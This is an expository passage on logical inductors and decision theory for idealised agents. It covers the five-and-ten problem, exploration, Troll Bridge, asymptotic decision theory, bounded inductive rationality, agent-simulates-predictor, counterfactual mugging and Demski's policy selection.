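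The market cannot reliably predict a sentence that is true exactly when its own price on day n is below a threshold. If the threshold is 50 cents, the day-n price tends to 50 cents as n grows, which is no better than always answering "50 per cent". But no one with a trader's limited abilities can do better, and these sentences do not distort the prices of other sentences. After day n, a program can calculate what the price was, and the sentence's price then moves to zero or $1.

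These sentences are also why self-trust has to be approximate. Suppose the threshold is 50 cents and the market prices the sentence about a later day, assuming that its price that day will be *exactly* 50 cents. The sentence is then false, so the market should price it near zero instead of adopting the later price. If the assumption is only that the later price will be *extremely close to* 50 cents, the market cannot predict which side of the threshold that price will fall on, so it prices the sentence at about 50 cents.

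### Limits of the guarantees

All these results describe what happens eventually, and the criterion doesn't constrain prices on any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that a logical inductor would still be a logical inductor if every price on day 23 were set to zero. The same holds for any finite number of days. The criterion therefore doesn't guarantee that tomorrow's prices will be sensible, even if an agent has to base a decision on them.

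The algorithm is also extremely slow. To check a set of prices, it goes through every assignment of true and false to the sentences that the big trader might trade. With 30 sentences there are more than a billion assignments, and each extra sentence doubles the number. It repeats this check on one candidate set after another until one passes. Garrabrant and colleagues describe the algorithm as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical", and warn that the bounds on how fast its prices converge are poor.

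A cleverer algorithm could remove some of this waste, but the self-referential sentences limit how much. Suppose a trader could calculate the day's price before placing its order. It could work out whether the price would be below 80 cents, then place a fixed order to buy or sell one share accordingly. A fixed order doesn't depend on the price, so it is continuous. The trader would gain about 20 cents or 80 cents each time, and would exploit the market. Therefore, no program fast enough to be a trader can compute a logical inductor's prices. Oesterheld and colleagues' agents need more computing power than their hypotheses for much the same reason.

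One cannot avoid the problem of early mistakes by using the limiting prices from the start. These prices are coherent, but they do not satisfy the criterion, which applies only to markets that a program can compute. No program can compute the limiting prices, because a sentence costs $1 in the limit exactly if PA proves it, and no program can decide which sentences are theorems of PA.

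## Choosing by the probabilities of a logical inductor

An agent that gets its beliefs about its own code from a logical inductor can also use those beliefs to choose an action. The obvious rule is to take the action with the highest expected payoff *conditional on taking it*. Suppose the market prices "the agent takes the $10 note" at 20 cents, and "the agent takes the $10 note and gets $10" at 18 cents. The probability of getting $10, given that the agent takes the note, is then 18/20, or 90 per cent. The agent uses such conditional probabilities to calculate each action's expected payoff. This is evidential decision theory, with the market in place of Dai's "mathematical intuition subroutine".

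Traders can also bet on a conditional probability directly. If the condition turns out to be false, the bet is void and the trader gets the stake back.

### A bet that never comes due

The refund allows the five-and-ten problem to recur. In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, Scott Garrabrant imagines a market in which one trader starts with most of the money. This trader bets that the agent will get $5 if it takes the $5 note and nothing if it takes the $10 note. No other trader can afford to move the prices back.

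| Condition of the bet | Expected payoff at the market's prices | What the agent does | What happens to the bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent takes the $5 | $5 | Takes it | The bet was accurate, so the trader loses nothing |
| The agent takes the $10 | $0 | Leaves it | The bet is void, so the trader loses nothing |

The trader loses no money, so it can do the same in every round, and the agent can keep taking the $5 forever. The logical induction criterion allows this because no trader can profit by correcting the price of a bet that is always void.

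A commenter asked whether new traders could solve the problem by entering the market before each decision, with enough money to keep the price of every action above some minimum. Sam Eisenstat replied that the rich trader would still lose nothing. It loses money only if the agent sometimes takes the $10, whatever probability the market assigns to that.

Eisenstat also pointed out that five-and-ten is too easy to show the full difficulty. The payoff of each note has a short proof, so an inductor that accepts proved statements at once and respects the rules for "and", "or" and "not" would solve the problem. Garrabrant's example matters when the agent cannot prove the consequences of its choices in time and has to learn them from experience.

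*Passing Troll Bridge* raises a further doubt about the example. A trader's budget limits only its possible losses, and once there is a proof that taking the $10 brings $10, a bet on that statement cannot lose. Even a poor trader may then place an enormous bet and outweigh the rich one. The post conjectures that one could steer any given inductor towards either note by choosing the order in which proofs arrive.

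A different approach changes what the traders predict. In *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals*, Benson-Tilsen gives each trader a possible action as input, so the market produces a separate set of beliefs for each action. Traders gain or lose only on their predictions for the action the agent actually took. Benson-Tilsen offers this as a natural baseline and expects it to still suffer from spurious counterfactuals.

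### Exploration

Garrabrant's own first repair is to make the agent take every action now and then:

```
def agent():
    if price("agent() = 5") < ε:  return 5
    if price("agent() = 10") < ε: return 10
    return the note with the higher conditional expected payoff
```

Here ε is a small number such as 0.01. The first two lines are the diagonal step with a low probability in place of a proof: if the market's probability that the agent will take a note is too low, the agent takes that note. These explorations are hard to predict for the same reason that sentences about their own prices are. If the agent never took the $10, the price of "agent() = 10" would fall below ε, and the agent would then take the $10. The price therefore stays near ε, and the agent takes the $10 in about 1 per cent of rounds. The rich trader's bets are now settled about a hundred times in 10,000 rounds, and it loses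 every time. The agent eventually takes the $10 in all but about 1 per cent of rounds.

The remaining 1 per cent can be dangerous. *Musings on Exploration* lists some actions that an agent should not try: launching a nuclear arsenal, flying downwards when near the ground, and overwriting its source code with random bits. A commenter replied that an agent can learn mostly from the explorations of simpler agents. For example, an agent with a brain of size 10^1000 can simulate one with a brain of size 10^999 in the same situation and see what happens. The post's author agreed that this speeds up learning, but pointed out that the standard rule still makes the agent explore infinitely often.

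The agent's estimates are also poor for actions it rarely takes. To get the probability of winning given an action, the agent divides the price of "the agent takes this action and wins" by the probability of the action, which magnifies any error in that price. If the action has a probability of 1 per cent, an error of 0.002 in the price becomes an error of 0.2 in the conditional probability.

Garrabrant's main objection is that the agent can now take an action either by preference or by exploration, and other things in the world may respond differently to the two. A version of Newcomb's problem illustrates this. The agent again chooses between a $5 note and a $10 note, but it also receives $100 multiplied by the probability that it takes the $5. The predictor gets this probability from the agent's own logical inductor. Taking the $5 corresponds to taking one box, and taking the $10 to taking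 both.

Let p be the market's price for "the agent takes the $5". The market can calculate its own prices, so p is a known number whichever action it conditions on.

| p | Expected payoff given the $5 | Expected payoff given the $10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | $104 | $109 |
| 0.50 | $55 | $60 |
| 0.01 | $6 | $11 |

In every row, taking the $10 pays exactly $5 more than taking the $5. Because the agent explores, it takes each note often enough for the market's estimates of these payoffs to become accurate, so it comes to take the $10 except when it explores. This puts it in the bottom row, where it earns about $11 a round, while an agent that nearly always took the $5 would earn about $104.

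An agent that follows the evidential rule thus does what causal decision theory recommends. The "tickle" defence predicts this for someone who knows the beliefs behind her own choice, and a logical inductor comes to know its own prices. The result depends on the predictor being unable to foresee the explorations. If it could, the agent would get $105 whenever it took the $5 and $10 whenever it took the $10, and it would learn to take the $5. Garrabrant similarly expects the exploring agent to learn to defect in a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent of about equal power that tries to imitate it. The opponent cannot foresee a random defection, so the agent gains by it and defects more and more. The opponent learns to expect defection, but the agent never learns that its own choices cause this change.

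### Troll Bridge

In a more hostile environment, the reward for an action can depend on whether the agent is exploring. In Eisenstat's Troll Bridge problem, the agent can cross a bridge or stay where it is. Staying yields a reward of 0.5, and crossing safely yields 1. But if the agent crosses because it is exploring, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0.

Suppose the agent explores in 2 per cent of rounds and tosses a coin to decide whether to cross in each one. Over 1,000 rounds, it will make about ten exploratory crossings.

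| The agent's habit when not exploring | Crossings | Average payoff from crossing | Average payoff from staying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 10 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Cross | 990 | 0.99 | 0.5 |

Either habit reinforces itself, because an agent that usually stays sees the bridge blow up every time it crosses, while the explosions have little effect on an agent that usually crosses. Demski, who describes the problem in *Troll Bridge*, doesn't consider this version very worrying, because an agent that starts out confident enough will keep crossing indefinitely. In the proof version, no amount of initial confidence helps.

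The troll's general rule is to blow up the bridge if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason". For an agent that acts only on proofs, the dumb reason is an inconsistency in PA. This gives the same problem as the earlier world in which action 1 pays 10 only if PA is consistent. The agent does not cross, but one can excuse it, since it cannot prove that its logic is consistent. An agent that weighs probabilities has no such excuse. Demski considers one with three rules:

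- If the probability of crossing is zero, cross.
- If the probability of staying is zero, stay.
- Otherwise take the action with the higher conditional expected payoff, and stay if they are equal.

The agent gives probability 1 to everything PA proves, and probability 0 only to what PA refutes. The troll blows up the bridge if the first rule makes the agent cross. If PA is sound, that rule never makes the agent cross, so the bridge is safe. Let L be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets 0".

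1. Suppose PA proves L. The agent is then certain that crossing pays 0, and it knows that staying pays 0.5.
2. Suppose it crosses anyway. The third rule would have made it stay, so it must have crossed because of the first rule.
3. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the agent gets 0. So if L is provable, L is true.
4. PA can carry out steps 1 to 3. By Löb's theorem, PA proves L.
5. The agent expects 0 from crossing, and stays.

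If a blown-up bridge paid 0.4999 and a safe crossing paid a million, the same derivation would go through and the agent would still stay, so it isn't weighing a risk. Making the agent cross when the two expectations are equal doesn't help either, because the troll can blow up the bridge in that case too.

Demski also reports that the argument works against an exploring agent with a logical inductor. Such an agent might cross safely for a long time, collecting 1 each round, then find the Löbian proof and stop. The post leaves out the derivation for this case. According to *Passing Troll Bridge*, the outcome depends on how the market reacts to a proof. If prices jump to $1 as soon as a proof arrives, the agent probably stops crossing. The standard algorithm can lead to the same failure, because a proof of L would let traders place unlimited bets on L without risk.

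*Passing Troll Bridge* therefore caps the number of shares a trader can trade at once, even in proved sentences. With the cap in place, a rich trader like the one that caused trouble in the five-and-ten problem can keep the agent crossing. This trader starts buying shares in a successful crossing when their price falls below 51 cents, and would spend its whole budget before the price reached 50.5 cents. Staying is worth 50 cents, so the agent crosses as long as the trader has money. To push the price down, other traders have to sell it shares for about 51 cents, and those shares nearly always turn out to be worth $1. A proof of L would no longer make the agent stay, so step 1 fails and the proof never appears.

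The solution relies on a plausible but unproved claim that the trader's opponents will run out of money first. It also requires that news of explosions reach the market no sooner than news of safe crossings. The capped market is not strictly a logical inductor, since a trader could exploit it by placing very rapidly growing bets on settled sentences. Its inventor says that every theorem in the original paper by Garrabrant and colleagues still holds for it, but calls the solution "horribly hacky" and would prefer one without exploration.

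### Is refusing to cross a mistake?

Some readers thought that the agent's reasoning was sound. One argued that an agent that acts only on proofs would cross only if it had proved that crossing is a good idea. It would then have proved its own consistency, which would make it inconsistent, so the bridge would blow up. Demski answered with the example of a chess player who sees a queen sacrifice that forces checkmate in four moves, but thinks, "Only bad players sacrifice their queen. A bad player would bungle the next four moves. So I had better not." Demski later conceded that a player may reasonably treat a foolish-looking move as a sign of an off day. The mistake is to do so when the move looks foolish only because of that inference. The agent that uses probabilities makes this mistake, since it has no independent reason to think that crossing is bad.

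Another commenter said that an observer who knows the agent's code and sees it step onto the bridge should infer that its reasoning has broken down and expect an explosion. But while the agent is still deciding, it should consider only what crossing would cause. Demski agreed, and said the example was meant to expose this problem.

*Musings on Exploration* argues that the exploration version is unfair. Almost every method of learning by trial has a step that a troll could punish, whether the method chooses at random or gives untried options a bonus for the information they would provide. Randomised trials are one of the best ways to find out what causes what, so we should not expect an agent to do well in a world that punishes them. This is a good answer to the troll that punishes exploration, but a weaker one to the proof version, where the bridge would be safe if the agent crossed.

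The post nevertheless argues against fixed exploration steps, because some mistakes are irreversible. It proposes that an agent should explore only when it expects the information to be worth the lost payoff and does not expect a trap. Such an agent must care about its total payoff over many rounds, whereas the agents above treat each round separately.

One commenter suggested that the agent could stop thinking before it reached the Löbian proof. Demski objected that the proof is short, so the agent would have to stop very early, when its beliefs are still unreliable. It would also need some way of knowing which thoughts to avoid.

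### Betting against an agent's counterfactuals

If conditional expectations make an agent choose badly at the bridge, it could evaluate actions by counterfactual expectations instead. Causal decision theory does this when it holds the contents of Newcomb's boxes fixed. Demski argues in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* that a bookmaker can take money from any agent whose counterfactual expectations differ from its conditional ones.

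Suppose an agent thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that it will choose option A. Conditional on choosing A, it expects to get $3, but it estimates that choosing A *would* bring $8.

1. Before the agent chooses, a bookmaker offers it a ticket. If the agent chooses A, the ticket pays $8 minus whatever the agent gets from A. If the agent chooses something else, the ticket is worthless.
2. The agent uses its ordinary probabilities to value the ticket at 0.2 × ($8 − $3), which is $1. It gladly pays 20 cents.
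3. When the agent comes to choose, the bookmaker offers to buy the ticket back for 10 cents. The agent now uses its counterfactual expectations. If it chose A, it would get $8 and the ticket would pay nothing. If it chose anything else, the ticket would also pay nothing.
4. So whatever the agent chooses, it prefers to sell the ticket as well. It has lost 10 cents.

The bookmaker needs no information that the agent lacks. For the argument to work, the agent must give A a positive probability, since otherwise it would not buy the ticket. The less likely A is, the smaller the loss. The argument also assumes that buying the ticket doesn't change how likely the agent is to choose A.

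Exploration leaves a gap in the argument. Suppose the agent takes A only when it explores, and can sell the ticket only together with the action it intends to take. It then sells the ticket in rounds where the ticket is worthless anyway, and keeps it in exploratory rounds, where it expects to profit. The bookmaker is certain to win only if the agent can sell the ticket whichever action it ends up taking.

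A similar argument appears in academic philosophy. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a single choice in which causal decision theory leads an agent to lose money on average, then extends it to a sequence of choices in which the loss is certain.

Troll Bridge is therefore an argument against choosing by conditional expectations, but a bookmaker can exploit an agent that chooses by expectations that differ from them. Demski proposes keeping separate conditional and counterfactual expectations that always agree in practice, without calculating one from the other. At the bridge, both expectations for crossing are 1. If PA proved L, as assumed in step 1 of the Löbian argument, the agent's conditional expectation for crossing would fall, but its counterfactual expectation need not. The agent could still cross because crossing looked best,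 in which case the bridge would hold and the derivation would fail. L is then not provable, so the conditional expectation also stays high and the bookmaker has no difference to exploit.

A troll could blow up the bridge whenever the two expectations differed. Demski considers that version uninteresting because the troll punishes everyone who does not use conditional expectations, and those who do use them never cross.

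Demski has not yet constructed a theory that works this way. The difficulty is to make the agent learn counterfactuals that match its conditional expectations. Take a Newcomb problem with $1 in the small box and $10 in the large one if a perfect predictor expects one-boxing. Two groups of traders bet on what each choice would bring:

| | One box would bring | Both boxes would bring |
|---|---|---|
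| Physical hypothesis, if one-boxing has probability p | $10p | $1 + $10p |
| Logical hypothesis | $10 | $1 |

When p is one half, the physical hypothesis predicts $5 for one box and $6 for both. The agent then takes one box and gets $10, as the logical hypothesis predicted. But most of the market believes the physical hypothesis and concludes that the large box was full, so both boxes would have brought $11. The agent will never find out otherwise, and the traders who bet that both boxes would bring $1 have probably lost their money for good. If the bets on the choice the agent didn't make had been void, traders who bet on the logical hypothesis would have made a profit. Demski would like a kind of bet that is void when the agent makes the other choice but does not respond to proofs like the one in Troll Bridge.

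### Testing whole models of the world

Asymptotic decision theory avoids conditioning on the agent's actions. It uses models of the world that are programs with a slot for a strategy, so anyone can run a model with a strategy that the agent has never followed. The agent has a short list of models and a short list of strategies. According to *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)*, it does the following in each round:

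1. Put its own behaviour into each model, and use a logical inductor to estimate the payoff. Discard any model whose estimate does not match the payoff the inductor expects in reality.
2. For each remaining model, estimate the payoff of an agent that uses whichever strategy on the list is best in that model.
3. Pick the model with the highest of these estimates, and do what that agent would do.

If the chosen model predicts a higher payoff than the agent receives, the model is less likely to survive the next round. The agent thus tries out promising models without exploration steps. A rich trader cannot permanently keep the agent from taking the $10 note, because the bets concern what a program returns when given the strategy "always take the $10", and running the program settles them even if the agent never takes the note.

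Asymptotic decision theory also succeeds in a Newcomb problem where the predictor is a weaker program than the agent. An agent that explores learns to take both boxes, because the predictor cannot foresee its rare explorations. In asymptotic decision theory, the correct model uses the strategy "always take one box" for both the choice and the prediction. Even a weak predictor can predict such a simple strategy, so the model predicts a payoff of a million. The agent relies on this model, takes one box and gets the million.

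The list of models has to be finite. Suppose there is a button that always gives an electric shock. One model predicts that the button will give a reward of 1 every time, a second that it will give one shock and then a reward of 1 for ever, a third that it will give two shocks first, and so on. Each shock refutes one model, but the next model predicts a reward on the next press, so the agent presses the button for ever. With only ten such models, it would stop after ten shocks. The theory also optimises each round separately, so it does not handle plans that take several steps.

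The later post uses the pretty and plain boxes to reject the theorem, from the original paper on the theory, that the agent does at least as well as any strategy on its list. It traces the error to a step that treats two strategies with equal payoffs as if they led to the same behaviour, although a mixture of equally good strategies can do worse than either. One possible defence of the theorem is that it concerns a limit that may be uncomputable, in which case no world could contain a simulation of the agent.

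Researchers had already set the theory aside for another reason. They mistakenly thought that two such agents would crash into each other in Chicken, a game in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. One model on each agent's list predicts that the opponent will swerve if the agent goes straight. If both agents kept going straight, the repeated crashes would lead each to discard that model. Under the remaining models, swerving is the better choice, so the agents cannot keep crashing forever.

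### Testing promises

Oesterheld and colleagues also considered maximising expected payoff with a logical inductor, and rejected it for Garrabrant's reasons. They think randomised actions could fix the method, but they don't want to require randomisation. Their theory of bounded inductive rationality uses no estimates for actions the agent doesn't take.

In each round, the agent picks an option and states how large a reward it expects, between 0 and 1. It *rejects* any hypothesis that promises more than this for its recommended option. A rational agent has to meet two conditions:

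- *No overestimation.* In the long run, its estimates are on average no higher than its rewards.
- *Coverage.* If it rejects a hypothesis infinitely often, it must have evidence against it. The evidence comes from test rounds, in which the agent takes the recommended option. The running total of reward minus promise over these tests must fall without limit in the rounds where the agent rejects the hypothesis.

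Either condition is easy to meet alone. An agent that always expects 0 never overestimates, and one that always expects 1 never rejects anything.

In the five-and-ten problem, let the $5 note give a reward of 0.5 and the $10 note a reward of 1. An agent that always took the $5 could not keep expecting more than 0.5, so it would keep rejecting the hypothesis "take the $10 and expect 1". That hypothesis delivers the promised reward in every test, so its running total would stay at zero and the agent would violate the second condition. A hypothesis that predicts a low reward for the $10 note has no effect, because hypotheses only make promises about the option they recommend. In Garrabrant's market, by contrast, a trader could keep the agent away from an option by betting that its reward would be low.

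The two conditions also lead to sensible bets on unknown digits of pi. Suppose the agent can take a sure reward x, which varies from round to round, or an option that pays the value of some distant binary digit, either 0 or 1. Following the hypothesis "take x and expect x" always earns what it predicts, so the agent's estimate must be at least x in all but finitely many rounds. Following the hypothesis "bet on the digit and expect 0.49" earns 0.5 on average if the digits are unpredictable, so the agent cannot keep rejecting that hypothesis either, and the same is true for 0.499, 0.4999 and so on. The agent must therefore expect at least the larger of x and one half, and since it must not overestimate, it must also earn that much. This requires nearly always taking the sure reward when x is 0.6, for example, and betting on the digit when x is 0.3.

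Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the auction among hypotheses meets both conditions. Each hypothesis also receives an allowance, so that it can bid again after running out of money. In round n, hypothesis i might receive 1/(n × i²). Over all rounds, each hypothesis's allowances add up to infinity, so it can always get another chance to bid. But the total given to all hypotheses in a round falls from about 1.6 in the first round to about 0.0016 in the thousandth, so the allowances hardly affect the agent's average estimate in the long run.

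Their next results are lower bounds on such an agent's average reward. If taking an option guarantees a minimum reward, and the agent can efficiently identify the option and calculate that minimum, then the agent's average reward is at least the average guaranteed minimum. The agent therefore learns to take one box in Newcomb's problem with a reliable predictor, because taking one box guarantees the million. If an option's rewards are random, or merely unpredictable to anyone with the agent's computing power, then the agent's average reward is at least their average value.

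As with logical inductors, these results only hold in the long run. Testing also carries some of the same danger as exploration, since the agent may take a disastrous option to test a hypothesis that predicts a high reward for it. The theory treats the reward in each round separately, so it doesn't account for options that ruin later rounds.

The theory also applies when two of these agents play a game against each other. Each player has a *maximin* payoff, the most it can guarantee by choosing a fixed move. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, this is 1, which a player guarantees by defecting. The theorem shows that, in the long run, neither agent averages less than its maximin payoff. It also shows that for any pattern of play that gives both players more than that, there are two agents that meet the criterion and end up arbitrarily close to it. Mutual cooperation gives each player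 2, so two such agents can learn to cooperate, whereas many learning methods always end in mutual defection.

Each agent tries only to maximise its current reward, so the agents do not cooperate out of fear of retaliation in later rounds. For cooperation to last, each agent must have evidence against hypotheses such as "defect and expect 2.5". Defecting earns a reward of 3 if the opponent cooperates and 1 if it defects, so this hypothesis fails its tests only if the opponent defects in more than a quarter of them. The two agents' tests therefore have to coincide often enough. The theorem shows that this happens for some pairs of agents. It does not show that it would happen for two agents designed separately, and it also allows pairs that nearly always defect.

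### Inductors playing each other

*Logical Inductors Converge to Correlated Equilibria (Kinda)* gives a more definite result for agents that use logical inductors directly. It considers agents of similar computing power that play the same game repeatedly. Each agent takes the action with the highest conditional expectation and explores more and more rarely. In a *Nash equilibrium*, each player chooses independently, and nobody can gain by changing strategy alone. In a *correlated equilibrium*, the players' moves may be connected, as when drivers obey a traffic light. Given what her own move suggests about the others' moves, no player would do better with a different one.

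The proof adapts an older result about players who make calibrated predictions of one another:

1. Group the rounds by the probabilities that an agent's inductor gives to the opponent's moves.
2. Because inductors are calibrated, the opponent's moves within each group occur about as often as the inductor predicted.
3. In each group, the agent nearly always takes the best action given those predictions.
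4. Now take all the rounds in which the agent made a particular move. They come from groups in which that move was best, so it was also best against the opponent's average behaviour in those rounds. If this holds for every move and every player, the long-run pattern is a correlated equilibrium.

A sketched example for Chicken shows how the two agents' moves could become correlated. One agent's inductor has a rich trader that makes swerving look bad on even-numbered days, and the other's has a similar trader for odd-numbered days. Each agent learns when the other will go straight, and swerves on those days. This pattern probably continues after the traders run out of money, because an agent that explores by going straight on a day when the other does too will crash.

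Steps 3 and 4 assume that an agent's own move gives it no information about what its opponent will do beyond its inductor's predictions. Otherwise the action that looks best conditionally may not be the best reply to what the opponent does. A commenter asked whether anyone had proved this assumption in a non-trivial case, such as a game between two perfectly symmetrical players.

The assumption fails when one inductor is much more powerful than the other. Suppose they play a version of matching pennies where each shows heads or tails. The stronger player is rewarded when the coins match. The weaker player gets 1 if they differ, 0.1 if both are heads, and 0 if both are tails. The stronger player can simulate the weaker one to predict which move it will prefer, but cannot predict its exploratory moves.

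If the weaker player could toss a fair coin in secret, it would average at least 0.5 per round. Instead, the stronger player matches every move the weaker player makes by preference, so the weaker player learns to show heads nearly all the time and earns about 0.1 per round. It can win with tails only when it explores. If it showed tails only when exploring, tails would always earn 1 and would soon look better than heads. It would then start to prefer tails, the stronger player would match it, and the average payoff from tails would fall. That average settles at about 0.1, the same as for heads, so the stronger player matches about nine in ten of the weaker player's rare tails. When the weaker player shows heads, the stronger player almost never shows tails. The long-run pattern is therefore not a correlated equilibrium, since a player who knew that her opponent was showing heads would do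 better to show tails.

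## How long to think before fixing a policy

Having more computing power than the other player is an advantage in that version of matching pennies, but in Newcomb's problem extra computing power can cost an agent the million.

### A strong agent and a weak predictor

If the predictor is a simple program and the agent has time to run it, the agent can work out what is in the opaque box before choosing.

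| What the agent computes | Payoff for the opaque box alone | Payoff for both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| The opaque box is full | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| The opaque box is empty | $0 | $1,000 |

Taking both boxes pays $1,000 more whether the opaque box is full or empty, so the agent takes both. The predictor is too weak to run the agent, but it can follow this short argument, so it leaves the opaque box empty and the agent gets $1,000. An agent too slow to run the predictor might have got the million.

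*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* quotes Gary Drescher on this problem, which LessWrong users call "agent simulates predictor", and gives a formal version due to Slepnev. The agent searches PA proofs of any length, while the predictor uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, but checks only proofs up to a fixed length. ZFC is stronger than PA and proves that PA is sound. The predictor fills the opaque box if it finds a proof that the agent will take only that box. Like modal UDT, the agent considers possible payoffs in descending order, starting with $1,001,000.

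The agent loses the million if it has the unlimited search in PA and the predictor has the short proofs in ZFC:

1. Suppose the predictor fills the box. Its search is finite, so PA can trace the search and prove that the box is full. PA therefore proves "taking both boxes leads to $1,001,000". The agent finds this proof first and takes both boxes.
2. Suppose the predictor leaves the box empty. PA can prove this too, so the agent finds that taking both boxes leads to $1,000. It finds no proof of a higher payoff, and again takes both boxes.
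3. ZFC can prove all this quickly. The predictor therefore finds a proof that the agent takes both boxes, and leaves the opaque box empty.

If the two sides swap systems, the agent gets the $1,000,000. The agent's search is now finite, so PA can prove what the agent does, and ZFC can prove that what PA proves about it is true. ZFC thus has a short proof that the box is full exactly when the agent takes one box. The agent concludes that taking one box leads to $1,000,000, so it takes one box.

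A commenter noted that in the losing case, the agent's axioms do not prove that the predictor's axioms are consistent. One could argue that an agent with no reason to trust its predictor is right to take both boxes. The commenter still worried that PA proves "taking one box leads to $0" but not "taking one box leads to $1,000,000".

The agent would do better if it chose before it had computed the prediction. Vladimir_Nesov sketches a way to do this using the diagonal step, which here keeps the agent from learning the predictor's answer too early. The predictor tries to prove that the agent will take one box, and fills the opaque box only if it succeeds. The agent first spends up to M steps looking for a proof that the predictor will fill the box, and takes both boxes if it finds one. If both reason soundly, the agent cannot find such a proof within M steps, because it would then take both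 boxes after the predictor had proved that it would take one. It may still find a proof of "if I take one box, the predictor fills the opaque box", and act on that.

Slepnev asked whether the predictor would simply expect the agent to take both boxes. Dai added that if the predictor fills the box, the agent can prove this by running the predictor, so the rule seems to work only by stopping the predictor from filling the box. Vladimir_Nesov replied that M is very small compared with what the agent could do. The agent finds the conditional proof early and decides without running the predictor. It thinks so briefly that a weak predictor may be able to follow its reasoning.

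Dai also asked how the agent could know which parts of the world to keep unpredictable. Vladimir_Nesov had no complete answer, but suggested that an agent might keep all sorts of facts unpredictable, as long as it could still predict them given its own action. The post leaves open whether one can prove that the agent takes one box and the predictor fills it.

### A bet on a digit of pi

The same conflict can arise when the predictor is perfect. In *counterfactual mugging*, Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, Omega gives the agent $1,000 only if the agent would have paid on heads. Martín Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) uses these amounts. An agent that could commit before the toss would commit to paying, because that is worth $450 on average, but once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses $100.

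The logical version replaces the coin with a distant digit of pi. Omega asks for the $100 if the digit is even, and pays the $1,000 if the digit is odd and the agent would have paid had it been even.

| Policy | If the digit is even | If the digit is odd | Average value before computing the digit | Value after computing that it is even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | −$100 | +$1,000 | +$450 | −$100 |
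| Refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The right answer therefore depends on when the agent chooses. Slepnev's post *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* describes a programmer who has to write the agent's algorithm before anybody can compute the digit, though the agent will be able to compute it by the time Omega asks. The programmer gives each parity a probability of one half, and so wants the agent to pay even after it sees a proof that the digit is even. But to the agent, this looks like having to pay because 2 + 2 = 4. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* contrasts a "stupid" agent, which cannot compute the digit and should agree to pay, with a "smart" one that can compute it.

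Some readers of *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* doubted that the bet was well defined. If the digit is odd, Omega has to work out what the agent would have done after verifying that it was even, and no correct verification could have that result. Another commenter proposed that Omega compare proofs of "if the digit is even, the agent pays" and "if the digit is even, the agent refuses", and believe the conditional with the shorter proof. But the digit's parity might have a very short proof, and then an agent could lose the reward through no fault of its own. One could reply that nobody would have committed to paying in such a case, since the agent would have known the digit from the start. Still, the rule is not reliable in general, because the misleading conditional had the shorter proof in the earlier problem about the consistency of PA.

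In a different objection, a commenter accepted the set-up but rejected the analogy with a coin. Updateless theories evaluate a strategy across a fixed collection of possible worlds, and an agent that sees a coin land learns only which of those worlds it is in. A proof about pi changes the collection, because it shows that one of the supposed worlds was never possible. The commenter concluded that the agent should not pay. The argument shows that a theory designed for coins does not automatically cover digits, but it does not remove the programmer's reason for wanting an agent that pays.

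It also matters how Omega picked the digit. If Omega already knows the digits of pi and always picks an even one, an agent that pays loses $100 every time. If Omega tosses a coin to decide whether an odd or an even digit will earn the reward, the bet is an ordinary gamble and the paradox disappears. *The many counterfactuals of counterfactual mugging* asks what the agent should believe about Omega's method. For example, if Omega takes the first digit of a huge tower of exponents, Benford's law makes small digits more likely, and the chance of an even digit is only about 39 per cent. At the stakes above, the agent should agree to pay as long as it thinks the chance of an even digit is below 10/11. It should therefore agree whether it puts that chance at 39 or 50 per cent, but a strong suspicion that Omega favours even digits would change its choice.

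*An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* places the bet in a sequence of similar bets on successive digits of pi, and chooses the strategy with the highest average payoff over the sequence. This avoids assigning a probability to a digit that the agent can compute. About half the digits are even, so paying averages about $450 and refusing averages nothing. Asymptotic decision theory would refuse, because it considers only the expected payoff in the current round, where the digit is settled. But the same bet belongs to another sequence that contains only even digits, where paying averages −$100. The choice of sequence therefore serves as a prior, and the post gives no general rule for making that choice.

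### Letting early beliefs choose the policy

Abram Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, divides the decision between an early and a late stage of one logical inductor. On problem n, the agent does the following:

1. Run the inductor for f(n) days, where f(n) is much smaller than n. For example, f(n) could be the logarithm of n.
2. Use the prices on that day to estimate how well each policy on a list would do. A policy here is a program that takes the inductor's prices on day n and returns an action.
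3. Run the inductor to day n, and let the best policy choose an action using the later prices.

Suppose n is 1,000,000 and f(n) is the logarithm to base 2, so the agent picks its policy after about 20 days. The price of "the digit is even" is still about 50 cents, and the policy of paying looks best. By day 1,000,000 the inductor may have settled the digit, but the agent pays anyway. A policy can still use the later prices for other purposes. For instance, one policy on the list might always take the action with the highest conditional expected payoff on day n.

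The agent learns to take the $10 note in the five-and-ten problem by occasionally picking a policy at random. The list of policies can grow with n, but only slowly. If it grew fast, it would always contain many policies whose values the inductor had not yet learned to estimate, and the policy with the highest estimate would usually be an overestimated one. Slower growth gives traders time to correct this by betting against the policies with the highest estimates.

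The method also gets the million from a weak predictor. Suppose the predictor can run the inductor for only 1,000 days. It cannot simulate an agent that thinks for 1,000,000 days, but it can reproduce the policy choice the agent makes on day 20. If that policy is to take one box whatever the later prices are, the predictor can foresee this and fill the box. If the predictor fills the box whenever it assigns one-boxing a probability of at least 95 per cent, the best policy is to take one box with a probability just above 95 per cent.

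Demski also applies the method to XOR blackmail, in which a predictor sends the agent a letter asking for money if either a rare disaster has happened or the agent will pay on receiving the letter, but not both. An agent that has read the letter can infer that if it pays, there was no disaster, and this may persuade it to pay. Suppose the disaster has a probability of 1 per cent and the letter asks for $1,000. An agent that pays gets the letter in the 99 per cent of cases without a disaster, so it loses $990 on average. An agent that refuses gets the letter only when there has been a disaster, and loses nothing by refusing. The disaster is equally likely for both agents, so an agent that picks its policy before the letter arrives will refuse.

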